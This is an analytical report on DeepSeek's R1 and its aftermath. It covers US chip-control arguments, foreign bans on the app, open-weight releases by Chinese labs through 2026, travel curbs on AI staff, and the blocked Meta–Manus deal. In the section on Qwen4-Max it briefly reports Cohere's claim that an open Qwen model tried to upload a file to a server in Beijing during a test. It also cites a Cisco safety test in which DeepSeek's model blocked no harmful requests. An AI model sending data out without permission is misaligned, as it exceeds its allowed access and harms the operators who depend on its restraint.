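Two days after the market fall, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American companies with plenty of chips had little reason to economise, while DeepSeek's engineers had fewer and so worked out how to train models efficiently. If China later learned to make its own advanced chips, it would have those methods as well. Brookings also pointed to a black market in chips and the ease of renting computing power in other countries. It recommended that Washington concentrate on outpacing China through investment and lighter regulation at home. It acknowledged that its argument depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

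Amodei, who had called for stronger controls a few weeks before, drew the opposite conclusion. He relied on reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which he guessed was a third to a half of what a major American developer had. He did not find R1 surprising, given that many chips and talented engineers. He wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful models of 2026 and 2027 to need, and argued that the controls were never meant to keep out a few tens of thousands. Smugglers could hide a $1 billion trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide a $100 billion one.

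R1 is poor evidence for either side because of its timing. DeepSeek's H800s complied with the 2022 rules, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) noted, and Chinese companies could buy them legally until the United States banned them in October 2023. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang therefore dated the first real restrictions to that month and thought it was too early to say that those restrictions had failed. R1 showed what a skilled team could do with chips it had probably bought before the ban. It did not show how such a team would manage several years later with old chips, when American companies had much better ones.

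Liang had said that the chip embargo was DeepSeek's main constraint. Supporters of the controls could cite this as a sign that the controls were working, but a shortage can hold a company back and also lead it to use chips more efficiently. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's inventions, because he thought the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. If the lower figure in the leaked transcript of Liang's 2026 talk is right, Amodei overestimated DeepSeek's resources, and Brookings had a stronger argument on this point than he acknowledged.

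Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took a middle position in testimony to Congress. He found "some merit" in parts of the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed chip controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the further claim that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips. His position fits the evidence best, because the controls did not stop a Chinese company from making a strong model in 2025 but could still limit how many experiments it ran and how many customers it served.

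### Restrictions on the app

Foreign governments acted against DeepSeek's chatbot much faster than they made any decisions about chips. Italy's data protection authority was first, ordering DeepSeek on 30 January to limit its processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect and opening an investigation. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, a reply the authority called "entirely unsatisfactory" in its press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

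Taiwan and Australia restricted their own officials' use of DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs cited the risk of leaks and cross-border data transfers, and placed DeepSeek under 2019 rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity. The rules also cover public schools and state-owned companies. On 4 February, Australia directed government bodies to block DeepSeek's products and remove any they found. Stephanie Foster, the head of the Home Affairs department, pointed to the amount of data that DeepSeek collected and the risk that a foreign government could demand it outside normal legal process, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The direction was still on the department's list, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, after February 2026.

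South Korea investigated most thoroughly. One market researcher estimated that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users there in the last week of January (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). Many agencies and companies had already blocked it at work by 15 February, when DeepSeek withdrew the app from South Korean stores on the advice of the privacy regulator. People who already had the app could go on using it. DeepSeek was much more cooperative than it had been with the Italians. According to the regulator, it admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law (Fortune, 2025).

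In April South Korea's regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission. It recommended that the company immediately delete the prompts it had passed to Volcano, a cloud business owned by ByteDance. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), DeepSeek had also said that it collected nothing from children under 14, but it did not check users' ages until the inspection was under way, and it had published its privacy policy only in Chinese and English. The Sun Malaysia reported that the app returned to South Korean app stores a few days after the findings, and Digital Policy Alert recorded the case as concluded in November.

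In the United States, NASA and the Navy told employees not to use DeepSeek, and members of the House of Representatives proposed banning it from all federal government devices. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* called for a nationwide ban under the law that Congress had passed against TikTok. It argued that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. It also cited a test by the American company Cisco in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful requests, while GPT-4o blocked 86%.

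The risk to data that CSIS identified comes only from DeepSeek's own app or website. The weak safeguards it criticized also affect anyone who uses the downloaded model without adding protections, and banning the app does not fix them. The Italian and South Korean regulators were able to hold DeepSeek accountable for its service because the company was still running it. They had no similar power over the downloaded model.

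### DeepSeek's new standing in China

China's leaders noticed DeepSeek before foreign investors did. On 20 January, the day of R1's release, Liang attended a meeting in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's annual work report. Geopolitechs listed nine speakers, including bankers, a robotics expert and a champion gymnast. Liang was the only one from a company that makes large language models. Officials must have chosen him before they knew how R1 would be received, so DeepSeek's earlier models had presumably earned him the invitation. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*, however, described the meeting as the moment when the top leadership noticed a company that had attracted little official attention.

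On 17 February Liang attended Xi Jinping's symposium with the heads of private companies. Six of them gave speeches, including the founders of the telecoms company Huawei and the robot maker Unitree, but Liang did not. The main state media did not name him at first, and observers identified him from video footage before a social media account of the state broadcaster confirmed his attendance, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*. *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) reported that analysts saw the meeting as a symbolic end to the government's crackdown on technology companies.

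Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, also spoke to Xi about chips that day, saying that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about American controls. He said he led a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Ren had good reason to sound confident in front of Xi, since Huawei sells the Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips.

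Local governments had already begun to use R1. In early February the Longgang district of Shenzhen connected the model to its computer systems to assist more than 20,000 civil servants. On 18 February the neighbouring Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek, as Shenzhen Government Online reported. According to Chinese media cited in TRT World's *China adopts DeepSeek artificial intelligence in local governments, ports* (2025), the authorities had asked local officials to use the chatbot to help make decisions.

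Only three weeks after R1's release, the state-owned port of Ningbo-Zhoushan said it was using DeepSeek to track cargo, vehicles and customs seals. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* found similar projects in Beijing and elsewhere, but no announcement that the central government would itself use the model. Among private companies, the carmaker BYD built DeepSeek into products, and Baidu and Tencent offered it alongside their own models.

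Some of these announcements probably had more to do with pleasing superiors than with useful work. The city of Xiamen's list of over 100 possible uses of AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a better idea of what officials wanted. Most of the uses were mundane, such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers mark homework, though several would have served state surveillance. Only a few entries on the list named DeepSeek, but R1's permissive licence let a district or a port try the model without paying DeepSeek.

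### What Washington and Beijing learned

Americans who disagreed about chip controls agreed that Chinese developers were close behind. Amodei put V3 near the level of American models seven to ten months older. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. The US government could keep DeepSeek off official devices and tighten the supply of chips, but it could not recall R1 after its release.

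R1 gave Beijing evidence that a private company could win prestige for China by releasing its work for free, and a capable model that officials could run themselves. Officials remained interested in such companies. In January 2026 the founder of MiniMax became the second head of an AI company to attend the premier's annual meeting, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

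R1 brought DeepSeek millions of users and the respect Liang had expected from publishing. It also made DeepSeek's people and methods valuable to the state, which later restricted travel by some AI developers' staff. Publishing R1 let everyone, including government officials, see within days how good it was, though an equally good closed model might have attracted the same official attention.

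## Open releases after R1, from 2025 to late 2026

Most other Chinese developers also released their best models openly, though they could have learned from R1 and kept their own private. By August 2026, as Webster observed, OpenAI and Anthropic faced cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers could run themselves. Alibaba made the clearest exception to open release in November 2026, when it launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept its weights private.

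### The main models

Size in this table means the total number of weights. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Size | Licence | Weights public | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | 671 billion | MIT | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Alibaba | Jan 2025 | — | Hosted only | No | — |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | ByteDance | Apr 2025 | 200 billion | Hosted only | No | Yes |
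| Qwen3 | Alibaba | Apr 2025 | 235 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | Jun 2025 | 456 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Ernie 4.5 | Baidu | Jun 2025 | Up to 424 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Jul 2025 | About 1 trillion | Modified MIT | Yes | Yes |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | MIT | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | By Aug 2026 | — | — | Yes | — |
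| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Aug 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Alibaba's own | Text-only version | Not at release |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Aug 2026 | — | — | Yes | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Oct 2026 | About 3 trillion | — | Yes | — |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Nov 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Hosted only | No | — |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | Dec 2026 | About 55 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes | — |

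The biggest open models grew about fourfold in eighteen months. V4-Pro was the largest open model in the world at its release, much larger than Kimi K2.6 (1.1 trillion weights) and GLM-5.1 (754 billion), according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Moonshot claimed the record three months later with Kimi K3, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026).

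These models cost less to run than their size suggests because they use a design called mixture of experts. Qwen3.8-Max has 512 blocks of weights, called experts, in each of its expert layers. For every token, a router picks ten of them, and one shared expert always runs. The model therefore uses only 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights for a given token, but the computer still has to hold all of them in memory. Few individuals could run the open flagships of 2026 at home. According to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* from 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service, the full version of Qwen3.8-Max needs at least two servers of Nvidia's B300 chips, and a compressed version fits on one.

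Baidu moved only partly from closed to open releases. After Ernie 4.5, Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that Baidu was releasing "some of its flagship models", and in November 2025 Baidu launched its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, as a hosted product. ByteDance published a technical report on Seed1.5-Thinking but not the model's weights.

The open models performed close to the best closed ones. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek, however, estimated in April that its V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the US government's AI testing centre placed GLM-5.3 about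 four months behind the American frontier in cyber capability.

### More conditions on the weights

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and V4 at launch. Its competitors now tend to sell hosted access first. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 and released the weights ten days later. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face.

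A delay of this kind makes the developer the model's only seller for a week or two. It also leaves time for outside tests, though none of these companies is known to have called off a release because of the results. Moonshot took at least one precaution earlier, when it cut data on hacking from K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

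Licences became stricter at Alibaba and Moonshot. Alibaba had released most Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, but wrote a special licence for Qwen3.8-Max. Anyone may still use, modify, host and sell the model, but a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Moonshot had already set a similar requirement for Kimi K2.

Under the stricter clause, a company that sells access to models or AI assistants for office work needs Alibaba's permission before using Qwen3.8-Max commercially if its whole group takes in more than $50 million over twelve months. Any large cloud company would easily pass that threshold, so the clause applies to the businesses best able to undercut Alibaba's own service. Moonshot's licence for K3 has a similar clause with different thresholds. DeepSeek kept the MIT License for V4, according to the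 model card, and so gave up any such control.

Alibaba's open release also has fewer features than the version it sells. 腾讯科技 compared the downloadable Qwen3.8 with the hosted Qwen3.8-Max and found that the open version handles only text and always reasons before answering. The hosted version accepts images, can answer without a reasoning phase and includes built-in tools. Its default context window is a million tokens, while the open version's is about 262,000, which users can extend with extra work. MiniMax similarly released weights for its video model H3 but kept in its cloud the parts that interpret source material and regenerate the video at higher resolution.

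### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1 and V4

DeepSeek still explained its methods at length in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on V4, as it had in its January 2025 paper on R1. The V4 report has more than 40 pages of main text, covering the model's architecture, training software and training stages.

After teaching V4 to predict text, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding. Each specialist first imitated good sample answers and then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had used for R1. DeepSeek then combined the specialists by training a single model, the student, to match them. The student writes its own answer, and at each step training compares the student's probabilities for the next token, s, with a specialist's, t. DeepSeek measures the gap with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

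D(s‖t) = Σ s(x) ln[s(x) / t(x)]

The sum runs over every possible next token x. If there are only two candidates, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is about −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. The penalty comes from the second token, to which the student gave five times the specialist's probability. If the student moves to 0.9 and 0.1, D falls to zero. Because the student trains on its own answers, the specialists correct mistakes that it actually makes.

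The V4 report also describes a method, which any competitor can copy, for processing long documents with less computation and memory. A language model stores data about every earlier token and uses it to generate the next one. V4 compresses this data lightly in some layers, where it uses only the most relevant entries, and heavily in others, where it uses all of them. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the stored data.

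DeepSeek disclosed the amount of training data for both R1's base model (14.8 trillion tokens) and V4-Pro (33 trillion). The V4 report has a section on how DeepSeek assembled the data, but the company offers the finished weights for download, not the data itself.

It was less forthcoming about computing power. DeepSeek had put V3's GPU-hours in the abstract of that model's report. The abstract and introduction for V4 give neither GPU-hours nor a cost. A rough estimate is still possible, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights:

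6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The same calculation for V3, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. V4-Pro's main training run therefore took roughly three times as much computation. These estimates exclude the specialists and all the experiments, and converting them to dollars would require knowing which chips DeepSeek used and how efficiently they ran.

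Safety is the weakest part of both documents. DeepSeek added its safety report on R1 only in September 2025, for *Nature*. The V4 report has sections on Chinese writing, web search, office work and coding, but none on safety. DeepSeek had less excuse for the omission in 2026, because by then it knew how to run safety tests and had seen how badly R1 did without a filter.

DeepSeek thus cut back little on what it disclosed, while Alibaba cut back more. Alibaba had published a full report two weeks after releasing Qwen3, but it released the Qwen3.8 weights with only short descriptions of the architecture, the later training and how to run the model. 腾讯科技 worked out some of the design from a configuration file but could not tell how Alibaba had trained a model of that size. Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 did explain how the company trained its own large model, including a system that copies the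 busiest experts onto extra chips so that the others do not have to wait.

### DeepSeek opens the software behind its service

On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the inference framework it uses to run its models for customers. The software splits a model across many chips, groups requests and assigns work to each chip. It also supports speculative decoding, in which a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. DeepInfer works on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). DeepSeek promised to add the code for its future models.

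A second release, deepseek-recipe, converts users' messages into tokens exactly as DeepSeek's own API does, so other companies hosting the model can offer the same behaviour as the original service.

Opening DeepInfer was a significant concession. 赵 (2026), in *重磅！DeepSeek宣布开源原生推理框架*, called the framework one of DeepSeek's most important trade secrets and said that no other leading model company had opened the framework it actually uses. Companies that published weights had kept their frameworks private, which made outside hosts less efficient and helped protect the developer's API revenue. With DeepInfer, 赵 wrote, large cloud companies might serve DeepSeek's models more cheaply than DeepSeek does.

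That is hard to reconcile with the leaked transcript of Liang's talk to investors in May, in which he argued that openness was safe because other hosts had higher costs than DeepSeek. Five months later, his company gave those hosts one of the main means of lowering their costs. Perhaps DeepSeek thinks its lead will last anyway, or cares more about spreading its models than about the revenue. It may also want Chinese cloud companies to run the models on Huawei's chips, which would make everyone less dependent on Nvidia.

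DeepSeek published operating figures with the software. According to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026), a single cluster was processing 155 trillion tokens a day, and each GPU brought in $38 an hour at off-peak prices. DeepSeek had published similar figures for one day in February 2025, when its services ran on an average of 1,814 H800 chips. If every token had been billed at R1's price, DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 that day. That is about $12.90 per GPU-hour, roughly a third of the new figure, against an assumed rental cost of $2 per GPU-hour.

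Neither number is DeepSeek's actual profit. In February 2025 the company earned much less than the theoretical amount, because V3 was cheaper than R1 and users paid for only part of the traffic. The chips used for the $38 figure may also cost more than H800s. Even so, DeepSeek appears to have had a comfortable margin when it gave DeepInfer away.

### How many people use the models

Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model, because a company that downloads one need not tell anyone, so downloads are the usual substitute. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that new Chinese open models received about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and new American ones about 16%. Downloads measure use poorly, because one automated system may download the same files hundreds of times, and a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to a million people.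 The Hugging Face figures also leave out Chinese download sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Token counts measure real use, but only of the developer's own service. DeepSeek processed about 776 billion tokens, counting both input and output, in its 24-hour sample from 27 to 28 February 2025. The 155 trillion reported in October 2026 is about 200 times as many. The number of people using DeepSeek cannot have grown nearly that much, but AI agents use far more tokens than a person chatting because they reread long files at every step of a task. Both figures come from DeepSeek, which may not have counted the same way each time.

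### Why developers give weights away

Webster's argument that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve everyone fits the differences between them quite well. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have no large cloud business, have released their flagship models openly, while ByteDance and Alibaba, which have more computing power, have more often kept theirs closed. Alibaba also designs its own Zhenwu chips and can serve the small Qwen4 model on them, as 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026) reported.

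But the chip shortage probably matters less to DeepSeek than it once did. V4 needs much less computation than V3.2 for long texts, and one cluster now handles a very large load. If scarce chips were DeepSeek's main reason for openness, it should have become more protective as serving took less computation, but it published DeepInfer.

Adoption abroad is a better reason to release models openly for a company that sells something else, as Alibaba does with its cloud services, than for a startup. Wide use brings a startup attention, which Webster thought helpful in finding investors and staff, but it does not pay for chips. The new licences suggest that Alibaba and Moonshot want outsiders to adopt their models without large cloud companies collecting most of the revenue.

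Liang has said that publishing helps DeepSeek recruit and keep engineers. This is plausible, and the V4 report names its authors in an appendix, but there is no hard evidence because no one has compared hiring at open and closed Chinese companies. Recruitment is also a better explanation for publishing papers than for releasing weights. ByteDance's engineers earned credit for their DAPO algorithm by publishing it with code and data, while ByteDance kept its flagship models closed.

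Chinese companies compete with American ones on price. According to *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026), Alibaba's international price for Qwen3.8-Max was 40% of Anthropic's price for Opus 5 on input tokens and 24% on output tokens. Open weights help keep prices low, since any host can offer the same model for less. But closed models can also be cheap. Alibaba priced the closed Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

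State support is less likely to have been the main cause. Meinhardt and colleagues concluded that it had played a substantial role, though not the only one, and that it might not continue. When Xi Jinping praised "open source and openness" in July 2026, he used a phrase that Webster traced to a 2017 national AI plan, which predates modern language models. In 2023, when officials had paid DeepSeek little attention, Liang promised to publish its work. Alibaba closed its flagship model four months after Xi's speech, so official encouragement did not oblige companies to publish.

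### The revenue case for closing

Training a model with trillions of weights is expensive, and a developer that publishes one has to compete with every company that hosts it. Developers show that they feel this pressure by selling access before releasing weights, reserving features for the hosted version and requiring large competitors to ask permission. Alibaba went further with its launch of Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026.

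Alibaba has long released models of moderate size openly while offering its larger "Max" models only through its own services. It kept Qwen-Max closed in 2024 and Qwen2.5-Max in 2025. Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with public weights, as 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) noted, and it is still the only one. Three months later, Alibaba returned to its old practice with Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the new model with earlier Qwen flagships, which makes the decision look more like a break with the past than it was.

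Safety may have played a part. Alibaba said it had removed training data that would make the model better at cyberattacks, kept data on finding and fixing software flaws, and added training to reduce the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The launch came three weeks after the Canadian company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. But such precautions would normally make a company more willing to publish a model, and Moonshot released its weights after also cutting hacking data.

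A general state ban does not fit the dates either. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro after MOFCOM proposed its new export controls in October. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). Officials could have made a private request to Alibaba alone, but no evidence of one has appeared. Alibaba most likely closed its flagship for commercial reasons, since it has the cloud and the customers to sell a hosted model and had done so before.

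On 4 December Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model in the same family that can run on a single graphics card when compressed. Faisal (2026) reported in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* that it uses the unrestricted Apache 2.0 licence and that the Qwen team promised more open models. Alibaba can attract developers with the small model and charge them for the large one.

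How much Alibaba can charge for Qwen4-Max depends on which models its competitors release for free. Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. However, Alibaba's own charts show Qwen4-Max scoring 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and Kimi K3.1 scoring 67.2. Customers who find Qwen4-Max too expensive can download Moonshot's model or pay another provider to run it.

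## Controls on staff, investors and company sales, 2025 to mid-2026

While DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers were giving their models away, Chinese officials tightened control over the people who made them and over who could invest in the companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources. The government has announced very little, but in April 2026 it publicly ordered the reversal of Meta's purchase of the startup Manus.

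### Advice to avoid the United States

The Wall Street Journal published the first major report of travel restrictions on 28 February 2025, less than six weeks after the release of R1, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) summarised the story for Reuters. Officials were discouraging executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

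Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that Washington would have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations. In their view, this had happened in 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at the request of the United States (Asia Business Daily, *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*).

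GZERO Media (2025) described the state's advice as a set of warnings from officials in technology hubs, including Beijing and Shanghai. The advice was not a ban. Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately answered Reuters' questions.

The Journal gave two examples. Liang Wenfeng had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February, but this is weak evidence because he avoids publicity anyway. The founder of another major AI startup had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. If the second account is right, officials were already giving such instructions before R1 made Chinese AI famous.

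### Passports at DeepSeek

In March 2025, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu published *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* in The Information, an American technology news site. Three people familiar with DeepSeek said its executives had barred some of the staff who develop its models from travelling abroad freely. Two other people told the reporters that the government of Zhejiang, the province where High-Flyer has its headquarters, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

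DeepSeek restricted travel, and the provincial government screened investors. Later accounts were less precise. NDTV wrote that the Chinese government now had a direct role in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek, which is a stronger claim than saying that the province screened visitors. NDTV also presented "national treasure", the reporters' phrase, as a label given by Xi Jinping's administration.

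High-Flyer enforced the travel restriction by holding the passports of some employees, including people in research and development, according to Firstpost. Nobody has established how many people this affected. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* put DeepSeek's total workforce at about 130 and said it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered the restriction. The original sources attributed the order to executives, who may well have acted on an official hint.

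Firstpost also quoted Kylie Robison, a journalist at The Verge, as saying the purpose was to protect information "that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". None of these accounts describes officials classifying DeepSeek's work. But an employer that holds its employees' passports can restrict their travel much as the State Secrets Law does for people in secret posts, even if none of their work is classified.

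The claim that someone warned recruiters to leave DeepSeek's staff alone has less support. Noqta, a little-known news site, reports it in *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (2026), but The Decoder and NDTV do not mention it in their accounts. Such a warning would be plausible, because a company that holds its engineers' passports evidently worries about losing staff.

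### State approval for trips abroad

By May 2026, government agencies had begun requiring certain AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). These specialists included startup founders, researchers and executives. Some engineers had already been required to report their trips, but had not necessarily needed permission.

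The sources did not know how many people the rule covered or how senior they had to be. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg (full text in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026).

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* added that researchers were handing over their passports to their employers, who presented this sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. Bloomberg's text doesn't mention anyone at Alibaba or DeepSeek handing over a passport. The Next Web also dated the DeepSeek passport story to 2026 instead of 2025, so its additions deserve some caution.

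China has long controlled the travel of people who work for the state. State-owned companies hold the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials, and the government has for years restricted trips by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers. These rules apply to particular posts, so executives who join a state company know that it will hold their passports. The new list is based on officials' judgement of how important each person is to the country, and it includes people who never chose to work for the state. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) also describes the focus on AI and the reach into private companies as new.

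The controls became broader and more public in September 2026. On 15 September the government imposed travel restrictions, including exit bans on people officials consider a danger to national security in industry or technology, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the approval requirement now extended to the spouses and children of people whose work the state considers vital to its security. These relatives need permission even for short trips, according to Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel* (2026).

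### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a startup founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company launched Manus in March 2025 and soon drew attention around the world. It had no model of its own, and Manus ran on Western language models (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

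In July 2025 Manus shut its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, where it re-incorporated its parent company. It also laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggested some reasons for leaving. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into a Manus funding round that included the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark. A company in Singapore might also find it easier to get Nvidia's advanced chips. Crellin added that the move got around Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

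On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, for a reported price of about $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. These promises answered American objections to the deal but must have made it look worse to Beijing. On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced an assessment of the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

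In March the NDRC, the state planner, summoned two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the rules on foreign investment, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to a Financial Times report citing three people with knowledge of the matter. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that the founders could still travel within the country. Chinese authorities routinely bar people from leaving during an investigation, so this measure was more familiar than the list of important AI staff.

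In a one-sentence statement on 27 April, the NDRC announced that its office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The statement did not name Meta or give reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law". According to Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security review rules that took effect in 2021.

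The buyer was incorporated in Delaware and the seller was a Singapore company, as Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* pointed out, so the deal formally had nothing to do with China. But Chinese officials could argue that the business had grown out of companies registered in Beijing, and they had said it still relied on Chinese talent and technology. They also had a more practical advantage, because the two founders were in China and could not go home.

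The deal was hard to reverse because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and investors such as Tencent had received their money. Meta nevertheless began to separate the businesses. From the start of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, about half the reported purchase price.

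In August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had created since Meta's purchase, and gave them until 23 August to save it. Xiao told employees that he expected to return to Singapore soon. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban, but that regulators led by the NDRC still had to approve the plan to undo the sale. By 3 September Manus was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

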